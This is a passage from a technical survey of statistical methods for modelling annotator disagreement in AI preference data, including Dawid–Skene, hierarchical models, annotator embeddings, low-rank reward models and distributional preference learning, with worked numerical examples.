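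Khetan and colleagues also derived a condition for when a fixed number of labels is better spread over as many items as possible. Their bound on the classifier's excess error contains a factor that depends on the annotators' accuracy and the number of labels per item. For annotators who are right 90% of the time, this factor is 1.56 with one label per item and 1.81 with two, so one label is better. At 70% accuracy, the factors are 6.25 and 5.13, so two labels are better. One label per item gives the lowest bound once accuracy reaches about 82.5%. The calculation assumes two possible answers, equally accurate annotators and a large dataset.

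In experiments, single labels were best even with much less accurate annotators. Khetan and colleagues simulated 1,000 annotators for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They divided 1.2 million labels among the images, varying the number per image from one to nine, and the error was lowest with one. They found the same with people's real labels of objects in MS-COCO photographs when they limited the total to 35,000 annotations.

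They also trained classifiers on all nine or so annotations per MS-COCO image. The F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false reports, was 0.433 with majority voting, 0.447 with ordinary EM and 0.451 with their algorithm. The algorithm's advantage over ordinary EM was small when each image had this many labels. Training on the dataset's final, corrected labels gave 0.512.

Later methods often train the classifier and the confusion matrices together in one neural network, as CrowdLayer did in 2018. Newer ones also let an annotator's error rates vary by item. Ibrahim and colleagues report that one of these, COINNet, classified 93.7% of images correctly on a dataset with human labels, compared with 61.4% for CrowdLayer. But these methods still assume that each image has a correct label.

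### Applying the model to a 70/30 split

A preference comparison need not have a correct answer. Suppose every comparison is between a brief reply and a detailed one, in random order. Seven in ten annotators always choose the brief reply, and the other three always choose the detailed one. The vote share for the brief reply is then 0.7 on every comparison, although no annotator ever makes a mistake.

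If ten such annotators label every comparison, the Dawid–Skene procedure starts with a probability of 0.7 that the brief reply is correct. The first M-step estimates the majority's accuracy as 0.7 and the minority's as 0.3. In the E-step, each of the seven votes for the brief reply multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3. Each of the three votes for the detailed reply does the same, because a vote from someone with an accuracy of 0.3 is evidence for the opposite answer. The odds become (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

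| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy of the majority | 0.70 | 0.9998 | 1 |
| Estimated accuracy of the minority | 0.30 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Probability that the brief reply is correct | 0.9998 | over 0.9999 | 1 |
| True vote share for the brief reply | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the model doesn't allow accuracies below 0.5, it treats the minority as random guessers and gives their votes no weight. The first iteration then gives the brief reply a probability of 0.997, and that probability still converges to 1.

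The same thing happens with one label per comparison. The first classifier in Khetan and colleagues' algorithm can correctly learn that 70% of people choose the brief reply. The second step keeps only the more likely answer, which is always the brief reply. The majority always agree with this answer and the minority never do, so the third step reverses every minority label. The retrained classifier then predicts the brief reply with certainty, which is a worse forecast of a random person's choice than the first classifier's 70%.

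The labels alone don't show that the majority is correct. They would fit equally well if the detailed reply were always correct and 70% of annotators were always wrong. Assuming that annotators are usually right rules this out, but for preferences it amounts to deciding that the majority's taste is correct.

The model can overstate agreement even when annotators don't fall into firm camps. Suppose all ten annotators waver and choose the brief reply 70% of the time. Over many comparisons, the model would estimate each annotator's accuracy at about 0.7, and a vote of seven to three would give the brief reply a probability of 0.97. With a hundred such annotators, a vote of 70 to 30 would raise that probability to almost 1. The extra votes make it clearer which reply is more popular, but its share of the vote is still 70%.

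The confusion matrices preserve some information about disagreement. In the 70/30 example, a developer could average the choices that the model predicts for each annotator and recover the vote share of 0.7. But one accuracy per person is too crude if the camps change with the subject. Someone who sides with the majority on length and against it on tone might have an estimated accuracy of 0.5, the same as a random guesser. Adding a difficulty parameter for each item, as the GLAD model does, doesn't solve the problem, because a comparison that divides tastes evenly would look like one that nobody could judge.

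### Reliability parameters in preference models

Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, adapted the approach to paired comparisons. They assume that each pair of objects has one true order, which a ranking model predicts from the objects' features, and that each annotator has some probability of reversing it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a Bradley–Terry version. If Δ is the reward gap r(B) − r(A), and w_j is the probability that annotator j reports the true order, then

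P(j chooses B) = w_j σ(Δ) + (1 − w_j) σ(−Δ)

An annotator with w_j = 1 follows the shared reward function, one with w_j = 0.5 guesses, and one with w_j = 0 reverses it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) instead uses a commitment level θ_j between 0 and 1, which changes how strongly an annotator responds to rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing B would be σ(θ_jΔ), where Δ is the reward gap. An annotator with a commitment level of 0.5 and a reward gap of 2 would choose B with the same probability as a fully committed annotator with a gap of 1. In both versions, annotators share one reward function and differ only in how faithfully they follow it.

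In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the Dawid–Skene model to preference data, with a third category for ties. They assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference", though they describe it as a statistical summary of conflicting views, not an objectively correct answer. On MultiPref, the model classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting. Huang and colleagues discard the ties and give closer votes less weight in training, so the comparisons that divide people most have the least influence. A seven-to-three split among equally reliable annotators has a weight of 0.56, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous vote.

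This improved benchmark scores in most of their tests. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with direct preference optimisation, which uses preference data without a separate reward model. Its win rate against a reference model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. A simpler method, dropping the comparisons on which annotators felt least confident, achieved about half of that gain, reaching 45.2%. For a Qwen model, the reliability method lowered the score from 78.2% to 77.1%. An overall win rate also can't show whether the trained model still reflects minority preferences.

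### When a label really is a mistake

Some labels are mistakes, and it would also be wrong to count them as tastes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from PRISM in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One response names Jacob Zuma and the other his successor, Cyril Ramaphosa. Someone who chose the outdated answer would probably be misinformed or careless.

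Carelessness also distorts vote shares. If the true share is p and a fraction c of the labels are coin tosses, the observed share will approach (1 − c)p + c/2. With a true share of 0.7 and 20% careless labels, that is 0.66. A developer can correct for this if they know c, but they need some way to find it.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, try to separate carelessness from disagreement. They study chatbot users who choose between replies from two different models. Their target is the share of the whole population that prefers a reply, so disagreement isn't automatically an error. Each user has an attentiveness level η_j between 0 and 1:

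P(j chooses B) = 0.5 + η_j (p(x) − 0.5)

A user with η_j = 0 chooses B with probability 1/2, and one with η_j = 1 chooses B with the same probability as a random member of the population. If one model is better, attentive users should choose its replies more often, so a developer can estimate η_j and discard labels from inattentive users.

The labels alone can't separate attentiveness from the vote share. As Cai and Li point out, a user chooses B 60% of the time if the average share is 0.6 and attention is full, or if the average share is 1 and attentiveness is 0.2. For most of their analysis, they assume the average share is known. They suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons labeled by engineers or language experts, but those experts' tastes may differ from the population's.

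The model also does not account for attentive users with firm minority tastes. In the 70/30 population, the best fit for someone who never chooses the brief reply is η_j = 0. Filtering out inattentive users would remove the whole minority and leave the brief reply with a 100% share.

Carelessness is easier to measure where taste plays no part. Researchers can check for it with golden questions, which are comparisons whose answers they already know, and with repeat labels, which show whether a person chooses consistently. Cai and Li explain that chat platforms can't readily use these checks, because users write their own prompts and don't have to judge anything twice. Developers who hire annotators can use both. An annotator who passed the checks and always preferred detailed replies would count as careful, with a minority taste.

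Some recent theoretical models also distinguish differences in taste from annotator error. Like *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a personal reward function, so people can disagree without anyone being unreliable. But fitting such a model requires estimating a reward function for each person, which takes much more information than estimating an error rate.

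## Learning each annotator's tastes from their other answers

Most annotators supply far too few labels to estimate a separate reward function for each of them. But tastes overlap, so a model can learn most of each function from everyone's labels and use a person's own labels only for what sets that person apart. Each comparison still needs only one label. If 1,000 annotators each label 50 comparisons and no two annotators share a comparison, the model has 50 labels from each person, even though each of the 50,000 comparisons has only one.

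Suppose each of those comparisons is between a brief reply and a detailed one, and annotators choose the brief reply 70% of the time. Two labels from the same person will match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) if everyone chooses the brief reply with probability 0.7, and every time if 70% of people always choose it and the rest never do. The match rate is 0.58 + 2v, where v is the variance across annotators in the probability of choosing the brief reply. Two linked labels on different comparisons can therefore replace a repeat label, provided that each person is equally likely to choose the brief reply in both. If someone's taste for brevity changes with the subject, those changes will look like random variation in their choices.

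### A hierarchical model

A hierarchical model gives each annotator a personal parameter and assumes that these parameters come from a common distribution, which the model also estimates. For the choice between brief and detailed replies, it could be

P(h chooses B on x) = σ(Δ(x) + u_h z(x)), with u_h ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Δ(x) is the shared reward gap, r(B) − r(A). The feature z(x) is 1 if B is the brief reply and −1 if A is. The personal term u_h is annotator h's extra liking for brevity. If B is the brief reply and Δ(x) = 0.5, an annotator with u_h = 1 chooses B with probability 0.82, and one with u_h = −1 chooses it with probability 0.38.

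The standard deviation τ controls how much annotators can differ. If τ is 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If τ is very large, other people's labels are almost useless for estimating a person's taste for brevity. A fuller model would have a personal term for each of several features.

Hierarchical models are simpler for ratings than for comparisons. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, fitted them to four datasets of offensive or hateful language, with one constant for each annotator and one for each text. An annotator's constant shows how harshly that person rates texts in general. In a comparison with randomly ordered responses, it would only show a habit of choosing the second response, so the model has to describe an annotator's taste as a preference for some feature of the responses.

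The common distribution pulls each annotator's estimate towards the population average, an effect called shrinkage. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can work directly with each person's probability of choosing the brief reply and assume that it follows a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 3. This distribution has a mean of 0.7 and has the same effect as adding ten imaginary labels to each person's own, seven of them for the brief reply. As an example, we can take three annotators who each chose the brief reply half the time.

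| Labels from the annotator | Brief replies chosen | Annotator's own fraction | Shrunken estimate | Weight on the annotator's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 17% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 83% |

The estimate for the second annotator is (5 + 7)/(10 + 10) = 0.60. With only two labels, an even split would be weak evidence of an unusual taste, so the estimate would stay near 0.7. With 50 labels, the estimate would depend mostly on the annotator's own answers.

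In practice, the model has to learn how strongly to shrink. In this example, v is 0.019, so two labels from the same person match 62% of the time instead of 58%. A higher match rate would imply that people differ more, so the model would shrink their estimates less.

### Annotator embeddings

People differ in many ways besides their taste for brevity, and a developer may not know which differences matter. An annotator embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns for each person, without anyone deciding in advance what the numbers mean.

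The simplest method adds one token per annotator to a language model's vocabulary, each with a random initial embedding. To predict how annotator 12 will label a text, the model takes the text followed by annotator 12's token as input. Training adjusts the model and the embeddings together, so annotators who label alike can end up with similar embeddings.

In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) compared annotator tokens with several other methods on seven datasets of emotions, social norms and abusive language. They used the macro F1 score, which averages performance over the two possible labels, to measure how well each model predicted individual annotators' labels. On all seven datasets, annotator tokens did better than a model given only the text. The score rose from 68.5 to 76.5 on posts from the social network Gab and from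 68.6 to 77.6 on tweets about Brexit, but only from 61.7 to 62.1 on Arabic tweets about women. A method that needs more computation, with a separate output layer for each annotator, did worse than tokens on every dataset.

Sarumi and colleagues describe an earlier method by Deng and colleagues (2023) that learned one embedding for each annotator and another for the pattern of their annotations, then weighted the two according to the text. The method helped most on tasks where annotators disagreed a lot. Demographic characteristics alone did not fully explain the differences between annotators.

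An annotator token is useless for someone who wasn't in the training data. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, avoids this by computing the embedding from a person's labels:

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding.
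2. A second network, the encoder, reads several comparisons that one annotator has labeled, along with the choices. It outputs a normal distribution over possible annotator embeddings, written z.
3. The system draws a z from that distribution.
4. A reward model reads z together with the embedding of a new response and gives the response a score.
5. The difference between two responses' scores gives a choice probability through the Bradley–Terry formula.

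Training maximises

E[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | labels) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the annotator's choices y. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q moves away from a fixed starting distribution p. Much like shrinkage, this penalty discourages unusual embeddings unless they improve the predictions enough to outweigh it. The only extra data this requires is a set of labels known to come from the same person.

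Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on two simulated users who compared responses from UltraFeedback. One always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. With GPT-2, a small language model, VPL correctly predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the figures were 76.4% and 47.2%. With four simulated users, each following a different criterion, VPL's accuracy on GPT-2 was only 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for Bradley–Terry.

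The design of these tests favoured personalisation. Poddar and colleagues removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, so the two users in the first test always chose opposite responses. If both users are equally common, no model that ignores which user is answering can be right more than half the time. Real annotators agree on many comparisons, and few judge by a single criterion.

### Low-rank reward models

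A low-rank model assumes that everyone's reward function is a mixture of the same few basic ones. *LoRe*, by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), writes annotator h's reward for response y to prompt x as

r_h(x, y) = w_h1 R_1(x, y) + … + w_hK R_K(x, y)

All annotators share the same K basic reward functions, but each has their own weights w_h, which can't be negative and add up to 1. Suppose the first basic function rewards brevity and the second rewards warmth, and B scores 2 higher than A on brevity but 1 lower on warmth. For an annotator with weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, the reward gap is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, so they choose B with probability 0.80. For an annotator with the weights reversed, the gap is −0.4 and the probability is 0.40.

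In practice, researchers learn the basic functions from data instead of naming them. Bose and colleagues use an existing reward model to turn each response into a 4,096-number embedding, then learn a linear map from the embedding to K scores. They fit the map and every annotator's weights together by minimising the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which they average within each annotator first so that prolific annotators don't dominate. For a new annotator, they freeze the basic functions and fit only the weights.

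The evaluation of LoRe on PRISM covered 1,286 people, with fewer than four training examples each on average. Half of these people supplied the data for training the basic functions, and the other half served as new annotators. LoRe predicted 71.0% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 62.5% for a single Bradley–Terry model. PAL, a 2024 method that represents each person as a mixture of prototypes, was right 70.8% of the time for people in its training data but only 59.0% for new ones.

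Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, reran the same methods and got a very different result. They also introduced meta reward modelling, which builds on LoRe by learning a good starting point for the weights. During training, it adjusts the weights by one step using a few of one person's labels, then checks the result on that person's other labels. It then changes the starting point and the basic functions so that one step will work better for the next person, with extra emphasis on people whose choices it predicts badly. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly on PRISM.

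| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry model | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| VPL | 61.4 | 64.3 |
| PAL | 64.9 | 61.5 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 63.0 |
| Meta reward modelling | not tested | 65.3 |

In the newer tests, LoRe did worse than a model that treats everyone the same, and the best personalised method gained less than one percentage point. LoRe's score differs by eight points between the two papers, so PRISM doesn't provide reliable evidence that about four labels per person are enough.

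More labels per person appear to help. Both papers also used a dataset of Reddit post summaries, with 40 annotators. With 100 training labels from each annotator in the training group, LoRe beat Bradley–Terry by 65.6% to 60.0% in the original tests and by 68.3% to 67.8% in the newer ones. Meta reward modelling reached 69.6% in the newer tests.

LoRe also beat the single Bradley–Terry model in simulations. Bose and colleagues created 2,000 artificial users whose tastes were weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models. In the most diverse version, LoRe was right 93.8% of the time and Bradley–Terry 86.4%. But LoRe assumes that tastes are weighted mixtures, so this mainly shows that it works when its assumption is true.

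Average accuracy also hides large differences between people. A version of meta reward modelling was right only 38% of the time for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst, which is worse than guessing. Some of these users may have had unusual tastes, but each had only a few test conversations, so others would have landed in the bottom tenth by chance.

### Sorting annotators into types

A model can assume that the population consists of a few types of annotator, instead of placing each annotator on a continuous scale. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) presents EM-DPO, which finds such types and trains a separate language model for each one. EM-DPO combines direct preference optimisation (DPO) with the expectation–maximisation procedure used to fit the Dawid–Skene model, but the hidden quantity it infers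 is each annotator's type rather than the correct answer to each item.

The developer chooses the number of types, K, and starts with K copies of a language model, one for each type. Each copy implies a reward for every response, which is the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the copy to its probability under the original model. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards under a copy gives the probability that an annotator of that type prefers one to the other. The algorithm then repeats two steps.

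In the E-step, it calculates the probability γ_hk that annotator h belongs to type k:

γ_hk = η_k L_hk / (η_1 L_h1 + … + η_K L_hK)

Here η_k is the current estimate of type k's share of the population, and L_hk is the product of the probabilities that copy k gives to annotator h's choices. The M-step sets η_k to the average of γ_hk over annotators and retrains every copy on all the labels, weighting each label by the probability that its annotator belongs to that copy's type.

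Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator. Type 1 chooses the brief reply 80% of the time, and type 2 chooses it 30% of the time. If an annotator has labeled one comparison and chose the brief reply, the probability that they are type 1 is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73. The probability rises to 0.94 if they chose the brief reply in four comparisons out of five, and to over 0.9999 if they chose it in 16 out of 20. Linked labels can therefore identify an annotator's type quickly if the types are distinct and the model already has each type's choice probabilities.

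Unlike the Dawid–Skene model, this approach can preserve a minority's preferences. In the earlier population, where 70% always choose the brief reply and 30% never do, the correct solution has two types with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. But EM may converge to a worse solution, and types that start out identical would stay identical because they receive the same updates. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore begin with a rough clustering of the annotators.

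They tested EM-DPO on 1,500 simulated annotators, each answering 32 questions from international opinion polls. Each annotator was assigned to Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan and answered at random according to that country's poll results. The average accuracy across the four countries was 73.0% for a single DPO model, 73.5% for EM-DPO, and 74.0% for models trained separately on each country with the labels known. Knowing every annotator's country therefore raised accuracy by only one percentage point, partly because the simulated annotators were so unpredictable. The test also favored EM-DPO somewhat by using whichever of its models suited each country best.

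### Rebuilding the vote share

Any of these models can predict how each annotator would have chosen on a comparison that only one of them labeled. To estimate the vote share:

1. Predict every annotator's probability of choosing B.
2. Average these probabilities, giving each annotator a weight that reflects the target population.

It's important to average probabilities instead of predicted choices. If everyone has a 70% chance of choosing the brief reply, counting predicted choices would give it a vote share of 100% instead of 70%.

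The weights correct for differences between the annotators and the target population. Suppose 80% of annotators are under 40, and the model predicts that 75% of annotators under 40 and 50% of older annotators would choose the brief reply. The unweighted average is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70. If half the target population is under 40, the estimate should be 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.625. Survey researchers call this combination of a hierarchical model and population weights "multilevel regression and poststratification". In jury learning, a related method that Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a developer decides what mix of people should sit on a "jury", and a model predicts how jurors drawn from that mix would vote.

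If annotators represent the target population and are assigned at random, a model that ignores their identity can learn the vote share, so modelling individuals might add little. Sarumi and colleagues combined their predictions for each text's annotators into a majority label. On the Brexit tweets, annotator tokens raised the score for individual labels by nine points, but the score for the majority label fell slightly, from 72.7 to 72.2. On the Arabic tweets, the majority-label score fell from 65.3 to 62.1. It rose on the other five datasets, in most cases by about two points or less. A majority label contains less information than a vote share, but these results show that much better predictions of individuals don't guarantee better predictions of the group.

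Individual models are more useful for estimating persistent disagreement and the taste distribution. They are also needed for reweighting, which works only if the characteristics used for the weights account for the relevant differences in taste. If the younger annotators in the pool like brevity more than other people their age, weighting by age won't correct the estimate.

Maurer and colleagues found some evidence that weights based on a few characteristics can miss a lot of what makes people disagree. They looked for effects that remained clearly different from zero after strong shrinkage. In two of their datasets, no annotator characteristic had such an effect on its own, although a few mattered in combination with each other or with features of the text. In a third dataset, they randomly divided more than 4,000 annotators into two halves with similar characteristics who had rated the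 same texts. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves, but the two groups may have differed less than this suggests, because an effect can narrowly miss the cut-off in one half by chance.

### How many labels each person must give

The number of labels needed depends on how much structure people's tastes share. For a fixed catalogue of items, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) give a nearly exact answer in *Preference Completion*. They arrange everyone's rewards in a table with one row for each of d₁ people and one column for each of d₂ items. They assume that the table has rank r, which means that r basic columns of tastes are enough to reproduce it, as in LoRe. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons that each person must label is

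r(1 + d₂/d₁)

With 1,000 people, 1,000 items and a rank of 5, this is 10. Without pooling across people, the number of labels needed from each person would grow at least in proportion to the number of items.

*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), has a similar result for people who fall into types. For each person, the algorithm counts each item's wins minus its losses. It then groups people with similar counts and fits a Bradley–Terry model to each group. If there are about as many people as items, r² labels per person, times logarithmic factors, are enough to put nearly everyone in the right one of r groups. The Bradley–Terry estimates stay close to the true values even if a few people are in the wrong group.

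These results don't apply to a typical preference dataset, in which every response is new. Under Park and colleagues' assumptions, the guaranteed error shrinks as (d₁ + d₂)/m gets smaller, where m is the total number of comparisons. If every comparison introduces two new responses, d₂ is 2m, so the ratio stays above 2 and more comparisons can't bring the guaranteed error towards zero. A model can't learn from one person's choice what others think of the two responses unless it can relate them to responses that other people have judged. Bose and colleagues also note that there are far too many possible responses to learn a separate column for each one. LoRe therefore computes its basic rewards from embeddings, as an ordinary reward model does.

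In *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) study people who each have an ideal point in a d-dimensional embedding of items and prefer whichever item is closer to it. Everyone uses the same measure of distance, but the researcher doesn't know what it is. Wang and colleagues prove that if each person labels d comparisons or fewer, and the items have no special structure, the researcher can learn nothing about this measure from the data. This is true even with infinitely many people who report exactly how much closer one item is than the other.

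The proof is based on counting unknowns. Each person adds at most d equations but also d unknowns, the coordinates of their ideal point, so adding more people doesn't help. For any proposed distance measure, some set of ideal points will fit the answers perfectly. Under this model, the 4,096-number embeddings in LoRe would require more than 4,096 labels per person.

Structure in the items or in people's tastes can reduce this number. If the items fall into categories that each vary in only a few dimensions, a few labels per person can help determine the measure of distance within a category, and a researcher can then combine the results. A hierarchical model adds structure to tastes by assuming that they come from one distribution and are unrelated to the comparisons people receive. This rules out many of the possibilities that the impossibility proof allows, in which each person's ideal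 point can be anywhere, including places that depend on which comparisons the person happened to label. With these assumptions, two labels per person could reveal the variance v in the earlier example.

Chidambaram and colleagues show that when the reward function is linear in a set of features, many labels from one person can identify that person's tastes if the comparisons vary enough. The number of different comparisons needed grows with the number of features. In Sarumi and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of modelling annotators was more closely related to the number of labels per annotator than to the number of annotators or texts. On most datasets, the benefit levelled off after a couple of hundred labels per person.

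Poddar and colleagues used VPL to select the questions whose answers would reveal most about a user's embedding. In simulated robot tasks, this matched the performance of random questions with half as many answers from each user. The method selects comparisons on which users tend to disagree, so a developer using it would also have to make sure that those comparisons didn't distort the estimated vote shares.

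### New annotators and uneven assignment

For someone with no labels, a hierarchical model can only predict the population average unless it knows something else about the person. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) includes annotators' characteristics in a low-rank model for this purpose, but such characteristics had weak effects in Maurer and colleagues' data, which limits how much this could help. Once a person has given a few labels, VPL can compute an embedding for them and LoRe can fit their weights. But Bose and colleagues found that VPL's predictions for new people barely improved with more of their labels, because its embeddings hardly changed.

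Estimating a vote share doesn't require predictions for every new person, only a sample of annotators whose tastes represent theirs. A more serious problem arises when annotators with different tastes label different kinds of comparison. Suppose programmers label only coding questions and choose the brief reply 90% of the time, while an equal number of other people label only requests for advice and choose it 50% of the time. There are at least two possible explanations:

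| Explanation | Vote share on coding | Vote share on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants brief answers to coding questions more often | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Programmers like brief answers more, whatever the question | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both fit the data perfectly. Linking more labels to each person doesn't help unless some people label both kinds of comparison. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an annotator's type is unrelated to the prompts they receive. That is reasonable if the developer assigns prompts at random, but much less plausible if annotators write their own, as in Anthropic's procedure.

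Uneven assignment can also happen by accident. In one of Maurer and colleagues' datasets, posts with many misspellings and non-standard words went to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. In the model, this appeared as an effect of religion on how people judge such posts. Maurer and colleagues attributed the apparent effect to how the posts and annotators were sampled, and warned that language models trained on the data might learn the same false pattern.

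### Why averaging estimates understates disagreement

Shrinkage improves the estimate for each annotator, but it makes annotators look more alike than they are. In the earlier beta distribution, the true variance between people is 0.019. The following table shows the variance a developer would find, on average, between annotators' raw fractions and between their shrunken estimates.

| Labels per annotator | True variance | Variance of raw fractions | Variance of shrunken estimates |
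|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.115 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.016 |

With two labels per annotator, the raw fractions overstate persistent disagreement sixfold because they include chance variation as well as differences in taste. The shrunken estimates understate it by the same factor, and even with 50 labels per annotator they understate the variance by a sixth.

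Vote shares can be wrong for the same reason. In the hierarchical model, suppose B is the brief reply, the shared gap Δ(x) is 2 and the personal terms u_h have a standard deviation of 2. If annotators have supplied very few labels, the model will estimate every personal term as roughly 0 and predict that each person chooses B with probability σ(2), or 0.88. But B's true vote share is the average of σ(2 + u_h) over the population, which is only about 0.78. People with negative personal terms lower the vote share by more than those with positive ones raise it, because a probability of 0.88 can rise by at most 0.12.

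To avoid both errors, a developer can keep the uncertainty about each annotator instead of using a single best estimate. The developer draws many plausible values of u_h for each person, computes a choice probability from each, and takes the mean and variance of all these probabilities. In the beta example, this restores the missing variance exactly, whether annotators have two labels each or 50.

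However, the correction depends on the assumed distribution. Suppose u_h is 2 for half of annotators and −2 for the other half. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance peaks at 0, a value no annotator has. Two labels per person on this kind of comparison determine only the mean and variance of people's choice probabilities, so they can't show that the assumed shape is wrong.

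## Fitting a set of reward functions to the vote shares

If labels are anonymous, nobody can work out an annotator's tastes from their other answers, but a developer may still be able to find a set of reward functions that disagree with one another as often as people do. Halpern and colleagues make this their goal. Because infinitely many taste distributions could produce the same vote shares, they accept any set that reproduces those shares instead of trying to recover the true distribution. None of the reward functions has to correspond to a real person or group. They also doubt that fixed groups describe people well, since tastes change with context and annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

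### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) used an early form of this approach in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their models output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. The distribution is meant to reflect how the response's score varies with "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or a passing error of judgement.

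The mean-and-variance version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response and assumes that scores are normally distributed. It draws the two scores independently, so

P(B chosen over A) = Φ((μ_B − μ_A) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Training uses the log loss, so one label per comparison is enough. If B's mean is 1, A's is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability of choosing B is 0.76. Raising B's standard deviation to 3 lowers the probability to 0.62.

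A response's win rates against different rivals are evidence of its variance. Suppose a response has a mean score of 0 and faces two rivals with fixed scores of −1 and 1. If its standard deviation is 1, it beats the weaker rival 84% of the time and the stronger one 16% of the time. If its standard deviation is 3, it beats them 63% and 37% of the time. With only one comparison per response, the model has to learn this pattern from similar responses.

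A categorical version outputs a probability for each of ten values evenly spaced across the range of scores. Unlike a normal distribution, the resulting distribution can have two peaks, as it should if half of people love a response and half hate it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of hidden context with r², the fraction of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. A lower r² indicates more hidden context. They tested this measure on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The original prompts made it easy to tell which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. They then trained versions of Llama 2 on the data, leaving out which criterion was used for each label.

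| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both versions, as expected. The absolute values are harder to interpret, because the categorical model has the same r² on harmlessness labels alone as the mean-and-variance model has on the mixture.

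The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The categorical model did so for 32% when Siththaranjan and colleagues compared mean scores, but for 13% when they compared the 1st percentile of each distribution. The 1st-percentile score penalises responses that are good by one criterion and terrible by the other. On harmless prompts, both scores were 66% accurate at judging helpfulness.

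These experiments show that single labels can reveal a large, deliberately created conflict between two criteria, but not how closely the predicted vote shares match those of real people. Hidden context includes momentary wavering as well as lasting differences in taste, so a wide distribution may reflect both.

Later work refined the distributions, and some researchers trained them on several labels per comparison. *PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the dataset of that name, describes a reward model whose scores follow a mixture of normal distributions. The model learns the components from ordinary single labels, then uses a small amount of data with explicit criteria to learn how much weight to give each component for a given prompt. On RPR, a dataset where the right choice depends on a criterion such as clarity or humour, it was right 83.2% of the time, compared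 with 65.9% for a Bradley–Terry model and 82.2% for MiCRo, an earlier method that also used explicit criteria. Zhou and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than agreement with vote shares.

All such models have a problem because they draw the two responses' scores independently. Suppose a grieving user could receive any of four replies: a clear religious one (R1), a rambling religious one (R2), a clear secular one (S1) or a rambling secular one (S2). Half of people rank them R1, R2, S1, S2 from best to worst, and the other half rank them S1, S2, R1, R2. Everyone prefers R1 to R2 and S1 to S2, and every choice between a religious and a secular reply splits people evenly.

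No independent score distributions can reproduce these vote shares. R1 always beats R2, so R1's lowest score must be at least as high as R2's highest. S2 sometimes beats R1, so S2's highest score must be above R1's lowest, and therefore above R2's highest. But the same argument with the religious and secular replies swapped shows that R2's highest score must be above S2's highest, which is a contradiction. Two reward functions, one for each half of the population, do reproduce all six vote shares exactly.

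### MixDPO and the strength of preferences

MixDPO uses a distribution over whole reward functions, but a very restricted one. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, start from direct preference optimisation, in which a language model's own probabilities imply a reward for each response. They multiply the reward gap by a random strength β:

P(B chosen over A) = E_β[σ(β(r(B) − r(A)))]

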